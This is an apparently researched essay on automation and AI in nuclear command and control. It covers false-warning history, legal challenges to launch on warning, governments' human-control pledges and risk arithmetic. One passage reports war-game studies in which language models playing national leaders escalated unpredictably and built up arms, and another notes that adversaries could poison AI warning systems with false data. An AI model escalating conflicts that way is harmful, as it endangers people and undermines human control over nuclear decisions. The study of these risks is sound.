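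Nobody knows how the loop would behave when both sides are already frightened. Two Soviet analysts, Alexei Arbatov and Alexander Savelyev, wrote in December 1987 that the two powers had never raised the readiness of their strategic forces at the same time (English translation in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *JPRS Report*, 1988). This claim depends on what counts as higher readiness, since the Soviet government announced precautions for its armed forces during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. These cases are few, and people made the decisions in all of them. They are good evidence that human checks have damped the loop so far, but we can learn little from them about the fully automatic systems that Raushenbakh had in mind.

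### What an exchange of information could change

Some of the most dangerous secrets concerned how each side would interpret an action. Arbatov and Savelyev explained that NATO planned for a war that would escalate in five stages: conventional fighting, tactical nuclear weapons, medium-range nuclear weapons, selective strategic strikes and total destruction. Soviet planners had never accepted these stages and regarded any first use of nuclear weapons as the start of an unlimited war. A NATO commander might therefore fire a few short-range nuclear weapons as a warning to stop, and Soviet officers would think an unlimited war had begun.

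Arbatov and Savelyev thought that discussing military doctrines might reduce such misreadings. They also wanted each government to tell the other when large numbers of bombers were taking off or missile submarines were leaving port, and why. The superpowers adopted some measures of this kind. In September 1987 they agreed to set up centres for reducing nuclear danger, and in 1988 to give notice of long-range missile launches. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to share warning data at a joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

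Advance notice of a missile test can keep it from starting a round of precautions. Notification helps much less once a real alert has begun, because accurate data would confirm that the enemy had raised its readiness, and the natural response would still be to raise one's own. A government planning a surprise attack would also send reassuring messages, so the information would be hardest to trust in a crisis.

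Raushenbakh is therefore only partly right to blame secrecy. Secrecy produces false signs and keeps engineers from testing the two systems together, but even two governments with perfect information could frighten each other into war if each answered every precaution with a larger one. Some of Arbatov and Savelyev's other proposals would reduce these responses. They suggested that each country keep its missile submarines away from the other's coast and stop using nuclear alerts to apply political pressure. They also wanted command systems that could survive an attack, so that leaders would have time to check a warning before acting on it.

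### Evidence from games with military AI

Recent experiments have simulated crises with automated forces or AI models on opposing sides. In a RAND war game published in 2020 by Yuna Wong and colleagues, human players directed forces that included autonomous weapons, and the weapons' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tried escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms against one another.

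These results fit Raushenbakh's argument but are weak evidence for it. Games leave out much of what restrains real governments, and the models that Rivera and colleagues used are now old. In their simulations, copies of the same model also played every country, and some escalation occurred even when the game began without a conflict, so part of the escalation may have come from the model's own tendencies rather than from the exchange between countries. Researchers could separate the two by running the same model against an opponent that never reacts, and then against one that does.

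Such an experiment would estimate the multiplier for a pair of models in a laboratory. Nobody outside the armed forces can do the same for a real American system and a Chinese or Russian one, because the systems are secret, and their owners have no opportunity to test them together.

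## The case for human control

In every nuclear alert so far, people have decided how far to respond, and few specialists want to change that. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, opposed AI in nuclear command when he ran the Pentagon's AI centre, and he still does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. Peters (2026), an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, which once defended the Star Wars software, also expects the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits, in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. It is harder to establish what human control requires in practice.

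### What a person adds

A leader who orders a nuclear attack has to justify it to colleagues, to the officers who carry it out and perhaps one day to a court. A computer cannot be held responsible in this way, but the officials who built and switched on a dead hand would be responsible for what it did, so this argument for human control is weakened. However, those officials would have made their choice before knowing the circumstances, which was York's complaint about a "preprogrammed President".

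On 23 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers agreed that if Soviet missiles in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the United States would attack the missile site. Four days later a missile shot one down and killed the pilot. A machine following the advisers' rule would have attacked, but Kennedy decided to wait. Officers in Cuba had fired without approval from Moscow, so an immediate reprisal would have punished Khrushchev for something he had not ordered, when the two leaders were close to a settlement.

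A person can also doubt a computer's warning. Borning points out that a computer system typically gives no sign when it has exceeded its limits. An officer can ask whether an attack makes sense at that moment, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he reported a satellite warning as false.

Doubting an order is harder, because armed forces train launch crews not to. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2017 that officers must refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen if he told a president he was not ready to proceed, Kehler said he did not know exactly. The people who assess the warning and advise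 the president are therefore best placed to stop a mistake, because they act before an order exists.

People also take time to decide, and in that time a rival can explain itself or back down. People can slow down an exchange of alarms like the one Raushenbakh imagined, if their missiles and war plans allow the delay. But under launch on warning, a president has a few minutes at most. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen, and asked how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

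People have failings too. Borning cites worrying figures on alcohol and drug abuse among military personnel with access to nuclear weapons, and expects leaders to show worse judgment than usual when they have only minutes to decide. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent. A declaration by a group of Nobel laureates who met in Chicago in 2025, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, called for human control over nuclear command and longer decision times. It also asked for a "two-person rule" for any decision to use nuclear force, because people are fallible.

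### Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, argued in the 1980s that launch on warning was both dangerous and illegal. A district court dismissed his first suit against the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, in July 1984. Three appeal judges heard the case in San Francisco on 10 July 1985.

In the hearing transcript of *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, defined launch on warning as any set of procedures for firing retaliatory missiles on an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. She argued that this violated the Constitution because it took away Congress's power to declare war, since a launch on a false warning would start a war that Congress had never considered. She also argued that it unconstitutionally gave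 the president's power as commander-in-chief to a computer, leaving him no discretion.

One judge asked whether Congress could fix these defects. Brisson answered that congressional approval would resolve the claim about declaring war but not the claim about the president's discretion. Her case applied only in peacetime and only to missiles meant to hit another country, so it did not cover Star Wars interceptors.

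A judge then restated her argument more sharply. If a machine could launch with no human involved, installing it would mean deciding in advance to fight a nuclear war if something beyond any leader's control happened. The president would have made that decision without Congress.

John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether a court should decide the matter at all, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. American courts decline to decide "political questions", disputes that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or that judges have no workable standard for resolving. Penrose said both descriptions fit this case. He added that Congress had approved the capability, if it existed, by paying for it. A judge replied that an appropriation is not by itself approval.

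Penrose also argued that presidents may order military action limited in scope and time, and that a missile launch would be limited in time. A judge answered, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

The judges also tested Johnson's side. One suggested that if foreign bombers had been approaching in about 1940, the president could have sent up fighters and struck the bombers' airfields without first convening Congress. Penrose agreed. The example is a serious problem for the claim about declaring war, because a president who answers a real attack is defending the country. The claim is persuasive only if the warning is false, and nobody can know that for certain when the missiles are launched.

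In November 1985 the court upheld the dismissal. According to a short Los Angeles Times news item, *The State* (1985), the court reasoned that Johnson had no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. It did not base its decision on the question being political.

Records later published by the National Security Archive show that the war plan had included an option to launch under attack since 1979. They do not prove the court wrong, because having an option is not the same as having a policy of using it. But the best evidence about actual practice was secret, so Johnson could hardly have produced it.

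Johnson sued again, in *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*, which was before the district court in San Francisco when Borning wrote in 1987. This time he claimed that the defence secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He now argued that subordinates, rather than a computer, would exercise the president's power, because the president would have no time to decide. This argument did not depend on showing that a machine could launch missiles by itself.

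In 1988 the same appeals court issued an opinion by Judge Beezer on a Californian's challenge to launch on warning, but the litigation did not end the practice.

Johnson's argument about subordinates also applies to AI. If software prepares the assessment, ranks the options and leaves a president two minutes to approve one, other people or their programs may have made most of the decision, even though the president signed the order.

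### What governments have promised

The nuclear powers began making formal promises about AI in 2022. According to ChinaTalk, the United States made its promise in a paragraph about unintended escalation in that year's Nuclear Posture Review. It promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In June 2022, Britain promised to keep its weapons under "human political control" however it used AI. France, Britain and the United States also made a joint promise in a paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

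On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this statement and the French and British wording on human control, and urges other states to make similar declarations.

These promises cover different things:

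| Date | Who | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | The country's nuclear weapons |
| July 2022 | France, Britain, United States | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use |
| October 2022 | United States | The same actions, with a human in the loop |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly (a demand on states) | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

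The American–Chinese wording is the narrowest because it covers the decision but not the assessment that leads to it or the transmission of the order. The word "informing" extends the 2022 promises to the warning itself, where mistakes are most likely to start.

American law does little to guarantee human control. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others proposed a bill to ban federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 contains a milder statement of policy, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement sets no penalty and does not define what action people must take.

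The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to United Nations records. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan abstained.

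Three of the states that voted no had already promised to keep humans in control, so they probably were not objecting to the principle. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote as consistent with the US government's wider outlook on advanced AI, since the United States also opposed another resolution on military AI.

The resolution also gave nuclear powers their own reasons to reject it. It demands human oversight of whole command systems, while their promises cover only particular actions. It urges them to publish doctrines on how they put human control into practice and to report voluntarily on the machinery involved. It opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian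 think tank, finds the resolution limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026. The United States and China announced an AI dialogue that month, which gives them a chance to explain what they meant in Lima.

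### What the promises leave open

None of the promises specifies when a human must make the decision. A British prime minister writes letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. That is human political control, although the prime minister may be dead when the commander opens the letter. A government could similarly argue that its leader had made the decision by switching on a dead hand. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would fit the American–Chinese wording even more easily, because duty officers in a bunker made the final decision.

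The promises do not define AI either. Speakers at the *PONI Live Debate*, held by CSIS, a Washington research centre, used a definition covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. Read literally, this includes much of the warning software of the 1980s. A narrower definition might exclude simple automatic rules, which can be just as dangerous.

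A person may also base a decision on information that machines have assembled. Borning foresaw this when contractors began to develop "data fusion", software that merges reports from many sensors into a single account of the situation. One industry manager argued that people could no longer merge so much data by hand. Borning replied that as the data grew and deadlines shortened, people would have less time to check the result.

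Scientific advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative first raised its doubts about relying on a human in the loop. Those doubts prompted a study, NTI (2025), which drew on interviews with 32 experts. The Arms Control Association reports that many experts fear an enemy could "poison" a system with false data. The person in the loop, though free to decide and careful in doing so, would then be deciding how to respond to an attack that was not happening.

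A human in the loop is a much stronger safeguard against false alarms with a second source of information. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning system produces a convincing false alarm once in ten years. If officers can check it against other sources and reject 99 out of 100 false alarms, one gets past them every 1,000 years on average. If they see only a summary written by the same system and reject just half, one gets past them every 20 years.

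Data fusion could also weaken dual phenomenology even if the rule stays in place. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar readings, a flaw in the model can make them agree, and the officers will see what look like two independent confirmations.

No government can yet verify another's promise to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show which program officers in a command post use for advice. A state that let foreign inspectors read the program would reveal how to deceive it, and could install a different version after they left. A government might also hide an automatic system to look responsible, or pretend to have one to look dangerous.

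Even an unverified promise to keep humans in control can have some effect within the country that makes it. It gives engineers a design requirement and officers a rule to cite when someone proposes removing a human check.

### Where AI is entering nuclear systems

No nuclear-armed government has said that it lets AI decide whether to launch, and public sources describe more plans for AI in nuclear command than working systems. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officials hope AI will speed up decisions and help orders get through quickly and securely. They also see uses for it in processing intelligence and managing maintenance and logistics. An error in a maintenance schedule is much less dangerous than an error in the intelligence that might reach a president during an alert.

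The same officials insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons, but they speak of keeping humans in the loop or "at least on the loop". Specialists generally say a human is in the loop if the system waits for that person's permission, and on the loop if it acts unless the person stops it. If the person is dead, confused or cut off, a system with a human in the loop does nothing, but one with a human on the loop goes ahead. The Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for critical actions, so keeping a human merely on the loop is consistent with that promise only for less important tasks.

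There is a reasonable case for using AI to speed up the work that leads to a president's decision. A Cold War president who waited for radar confirmation had at most eight minutes for the conference, the briefing and the decision. If the conference and briefing took four minutes and software halved that, he would have six minutes to decide instead of four. He would benefit only if officers gave him the saved time instead of using it for more analysis, and if the faster assessment was as reliable as the slower one.

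Peters recommends that the Pentagon use AI, including language models, to study how a conflict might escalate, a use further from the launch order. Officers could spend months examining the results before a crisis, but the models might give them a mistaken idea of how an enemy would respond, as RYAN's designers gave the KGB.

Russia's clearer example of automation is a weapon rather than a command post. In October 2025 President Putin announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Radio barely penetrates deep water, so the torpedo must steer itself for most of its journey. A person can order its launch but may have little or no control over it afterwards.

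Secrecy makes the current situation hard to judge. AI could also influence nuclear decisions without being installed in a nuclear system. For example, an agency that supplies warning centres with intelligence might start using it to sort satellite images. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks, at a time when armed forces are increasingly using AI in their other work.

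### From principle to operating rules

Several proposals in 2026 tried to make human control more specific. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February meeting at which specialists concluded that governments could do much to limit the dangers of AI in nuclear command, and also discussed how AI might reduce nuclear risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposed fail-safe reviews could check whether such safeguards worked.

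On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), he also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI follows the chain of command. Nuclear forces would need more precise rules, because a system can follow the chain of command perfectly and still give the president a wrong assessment.

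One such rule could forbid officers to count two sensors as independent if the same model interpreted both. Another could guarantee officers access to the original readings and require them to record their own judgement before they see the machine's output. Reviewers could test these rules in exercises by feeding the system a false attack and counting how many officers recognised it as false. Governments could also tell one another which rules they had adopted without revealing any software, although a rival would have to trust that officers followed them.

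Such checks would slow the response by design. A government that relies on launch on warning has only a few minutes for them, and officers would be under pressure to skip them when an alarm looked real. Governments could reduce that pressure by relying more on forces that can survive an attack, since their leaders could then wait for the checks to finish without losing the ability to retaliate.

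## How often warnings are false and what has stopped them

Nuclear warning systems have often reported attacks that were not happening, and each time people recognised the error before anyone fired a missile. Five false warnings show what evidence those people had. Governments have released records on some of them, which often contradict popular accounts.

### The moonrise of October 1960

On 5 October 1960, NORAD received a false warning of a massive Soviet attack after a new radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon. The warning's stated certainty was 99.9% (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*).

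A radar measures distance by timing an echo. A pulse takes about 0.02 seconds to travel to a missile 3,000 kilometres away and back, but about 2.6 seconds to the moon and back. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the computer matches the late echo with a recent pulse, it will place the moon within missile range.

Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was, and learned that he was at the United Nations in New York. According to *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, from the popular website Today I Found Out, Slemon reasoned that the Soviet Union would not attack a country its leader was visiting, and called off the alert. This was a good reason to doubt the warning, but Slemon had it only because Khrushchev happened to be in the United States.

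Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says NORAD went to its "maximum alert level". A 1973 version, reproduced by the Danish peace archive Det danske Fredsakademi, adds that crews fuelled missiles, officers put their fingers on buttons, and the error took 20 minutes to find. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a secret Pentagon history, says only that people quickly understood the report was false. The United States had few missiles to fire on warning in 1960, since the first Minutemen did not enter service until 1962. A mistaken response would most likely have begun with bombers, which needed a further order before they could attack.

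### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon showed a mass missile attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but neither the president nor the defence secretary was aboard.

UPI (2019) attributes the false alarm to a drill that NORAD's systems registered as a real attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes it to a technician who put a training tape into the computer by mistake. The declassified records are less definite. Software that NORAD was using to simulate an attack and test its computers somehow reached the live warning displays. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote four months later that he was not sure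 whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, and his engineers could not reproduce it.

NORAD officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. They checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Borning says the alert lasted six minutes, while the National Security Archive says NORAD concluded the warning was false eight minutes after it appeared.

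NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for running such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the false alerts, it got a separate test centre in Colorado Springs.

The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one, on another night. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Odom first reported about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

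The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. It also fits the number 2,200, because the June fault inserted twos among zeros. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November, so he or Brzezinski may have merged the two events.

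### The failed chip of June 1980

On 3 June a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions required this at any indication of attack. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. A little later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

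According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers decided within minutes that the data were wrong because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. An officer at the Pentagon then called a Threat Assessment Conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. Because of the conference, the Pacific Command's flying command post took off as a precaution. It did so after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for hours.

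The fault arose in the messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These test messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, and Borning points out that the system lacked the standard methods for detecting altered messages.

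Borning writes that officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. Defence secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), that the incident lasted about 30 minutes, but he was probably counting the whole episode. He also reported a six-second fault on 28 May, which staff recognised at once.

After 3 June, engineers changed the software to recognise the fault if it recurred. It did recur on 6 June, but the changed software did not identify it immediately, so bomber crews started their engines again. Brown later wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

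### Petrov's alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false because the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

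Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the staff watching the satellite's pictures had not seen a launch. Within minutes he reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about 50% sure. Roughly a quarter of an hour after the first alarm, Soviet radars had still detected no missiles, which confirmed that he was right.

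Petrov's duty was to assess the satellite data and report to his superiors. He had no authority to launch anything and no button to press, though in many popular versions of the story he refuses to press one. Only the country's leaders, acting through the General Staff, could order an attack. If he had endorsed the warning, they would have had to decide whether to believe it before the radars could check it.

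In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in saying so. Most details of the incident come from the later recollections of Petrov and his commander, Yuri Votintsev. Without the Soviet records, nobody can tell how far up the chain of command the warning went.

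### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar near Murmansk detected it. The rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

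The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers followed the rocket's path and concluded within about eight minutes that it was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, as planned.

Yeltsin could use the briefcase to consult his commanders as well as to order an attack, so opening it did not mean that he was about to fire. Some accounts describe him as minutes from ordering an attack, but Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, argued in 1997 that accounts of the incident had exaggerated the danger. The public evidence is mainly Yeltsin's remarks and later interviews.

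In this case the radar had correctly detected a rocket. More reliable equipment would not have prevented the alarm, but a message passed on to the radar crew probably would have.

### Counting the warnings

These cases are a tiny fraction of all false warnings. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, counted 20,784 false indications of attack in the American system from 1977 to 1984. NORAD judged about one in 18 serious enough to call a Missile Display Conference to evaluate a possible threat. It held 1,152 of these conferences in those eight years, or almost three a week.

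NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers and communications sent out false information two or three times a year. Most of the conferences must therefore have begun when a sensor detected a real object. Some of these objects were missiles, and the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* puts Soviet test launches in the early 1980s at 50 to 60 a year. Tests of the American system could also cause a conference. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), NORAD called one on 5 March 1980 after the system classed a simulated target at a radar not yet in service as a real one.

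Threat Assessment Conferences were much rarer. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, lists five between October 1979 and June 1980:

| Date | Cause |
|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar took an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine missile |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data reached the live system |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet submarine missiles launched in training, one on a possible course for the United States |
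| 3 June 1980 | The failed chip |
| 6 June 1980 | The same chip |

Hart and Goldwater leave out the last of these. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says officers resolved the alarm before it reached that level.

In the October alarm, which had little press coverage, Odom received a call at four in the morning about a missile off the coast of Oregon. *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March the missiles were real, and Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

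### Sennott's calculation

Linn Sennott, a mathematician at Illinois State University, used the conference count in her chapter for Gromyko and Hellman. She thought that a single false alarm was unlikely to start a war, because officers dealt with so many, but that a second alarm might seem to confirm the first if it arrived before they had resolved it.

Suppose that there are *n* false alarms a year and that each stays open for *t* years. An alarm is then open for a fraction *nt* of the year, which is also the chance that a new alarm arrives while another is open. Since *n* new alarms arrive each year, the expected number of overlaps is:

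n × nt = n²t a year, or one every 1/(n²t) years

The time officers took to resolve an alarm was secret. Sennott knew of reports that it typically took at least one minute, and that one alarm had lasted six, so she used the midpoint of 3.5 minutes. That is about 0.00000666 of a year. With 144 alarms a year:

144 × 144 × 0.00000666 ≈ 0.138 overlaps a year, or one about every seven years

Doubling the number of alarms quadruples the number of overlaps, because there are twice as many alarms and each is twice as likely to occur while another is still unresolved.

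She treated dual phenomenology, the rule that satellites and radar must both report an attack, the same way. The rule fails if a false radar alarm arrives while a false satellite alarm is open. The order matters because satellites would detect a real missile before radar did. With *s* satellite alarms and *r* radar alarms a year, and each satellite alarm open for *t* years, this happens once every 1/(*srt*) years. With 100 of each alarm a year, it would happen about once every 15 years. If the 144 alarms had been evenly divided between the two systems, it would happen about once every 29 years.

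### Testing the assumptions

Sennott assumed a fairly steady rate of alarms, but the number of conferences changed a great deal from year to year. The right-hand column applies her formula to each year's count:

| Year | Conferences | Years between overlaps at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 81 |
| 1978 | 70 | 31 |
| 1979 | 78 | 25 |
| 1980 | 149 | 6.8 |
| 1981 | 186 | 4.3 |
| 1982 | 218 | 3.2 |
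| 1983 | 255 | 2.3 |
| 1984 | 153 | 6.4 |

Together, the yearly rates predict about 1.4 overlaps over the eight years, compared with 1.1 at a steady rate of 144 a year. The uneven rate therefore makes little difference to the total, but most of the risk falls in a few bad years. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) observes that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new. New American radars entered service in 1980, which may explain part of the rise.

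Her formula uses only the average time to resolve an alarm, so the spread of times around that average doesn't affect the result. But she had to guess the average. At one minute, overlaps would come about every 25 years, and at six minutes about every four. A few long alarms would raise the average. If one in 20 lasted 30 minutes, as Brown reported for 3 June, and the rest averaged 3.5, overlaps would come about every five years.

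She also assumed that alarms occur independently. As she notes, alarms that cluster would overlap more often, and they did cluster in 1980, when one chip caused three incidents in ten days. But alarms with a common cause do not necessarily make each other more credible. On 3 June several false attacks appeared within minutes, and the differences between them helped officers recognise the error.

Overlapping alarms are therefore dangerous only if the second seems to fit the first. None of the five Threat Assessment Conferences on GAO's list arose from two unrelated alarms. The count of 144 also includes real missile tests, though a real launch during a false alarm could be more convincing than a second false alarm.

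At least one convincing overlap occurred, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 28 October 1962, a radar crew in New Jersey was running a test tape that simulated a missile from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The crew reported to NORAD that a missile was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. NORAD's staff concluded the report was false only after the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. The tape and the satellite were both routine, and neither would have been convincing alone.

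### What a record without a launch proves

In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for RAND, Barrett describes inadvertent nuclear war as a conflict that begins when one country misinterprets an event, such as an exercise or a malfunction, as a sign of nuclear attack or a provocation. Earlier, in 2013, he and two colleagues published a mathematical model of this risk for the United States and Russia. It combines the rate of false alarms with estimates of how often crises occur and how likely leaders are to launch in response to a false alarm. Their average estimate of the risk was 1% to 2% a year, depending on whether leaders would launch only in a crisis. The uncertainty ranged from well below 0.1% to about 7%.

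Martin Hellman, co-editor of the book containing Sennott's chapter, used another method in 2008. He multiplied the chances of each step from a provocation, through a crisis like the one over Cuba, to nuclear war, and estimated the risk at between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. His estimate covers wars that leaders choose in a crisis and wars that start by mistake, but leaves out other routes to war, so the two results are not directly comparable.

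Both estimates depend heavily on judgement, because nobody has observed the last step. Suppose that the yearly chance of a war caused by a false warning had been constant since 1960. With a risk of 1%, the chance of getting through the 66 years to 2026 would have been:

0.99⁶⁶ ≈ 52%

If the risk had been 4.5% a year, the chance of no launch would still have been about 5%. The absence of a launch is good evidence against a risk of 10% a year, but it hardly helps distinguish 1% from 0.01%. This evidence is also somewhat weaker than it looks, because few people might have survived a nuclear war to do the calculation.

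The five correct judgements described here are also too few to show that officers rarely accept serious false warnings. If officers wrongly accepted 45% of them, the chance of rejecting all five would still be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Accepting a warning would not by itself have meant war, because others still had to agree and a leader had to give the order.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

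*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives a general reason to distrust a good safety record. Some systems combine the tight coupling that worried Bracken with unforeseeable interactions between parts. Perrow called accidents in such systems normal because the design makes them inevitable, though they may be rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each new device can interact with the others.

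Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run dangerous operations with very few accidents. In their view, known as high-reliability theory, an organisation can achieve this if its leaders put safety first, its people and equipment back each other up, and it trains its staff constantly and learns from its mistakes.

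Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow's. The false warnings are part of the evidence, because safety measures helped cause three of them. Routine tests caused or contributed to the warnings of 1962 and 1979, and the June 1980 alarm came from messages sent only to check the lines.

But a backup also exposed the error in June 1980, when officers compared NORAD's warning with data they received directly from the sensors. The direct link helped because the failed chip could not affect it. The line-checking messages were dangerous because they passed through the same chip as a real warning and looked like one.

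Sagan also argued that the organisation learned badly. According to the National Security Archive, he criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of faults in the design, and for persuading themselves that the system was foolproof. The GAO had warned the Air Force about NORAD's computers, but found that the service still accepted the deficient system in September 1979, weeks before the first big alarm. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in November 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

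The organisation did learn some things. No fighters took off in June 1980. NORAD changed the format of its line-checking messages and installed a display of what it was sending. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct data before alerting the bombers. Charles Bowsher, who headed GAO, put the cost of the fixes at more than $16 million. But Bowsher (1985) also testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events had not stopped. NORAD and the other command posts still processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same information. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences by 1985.

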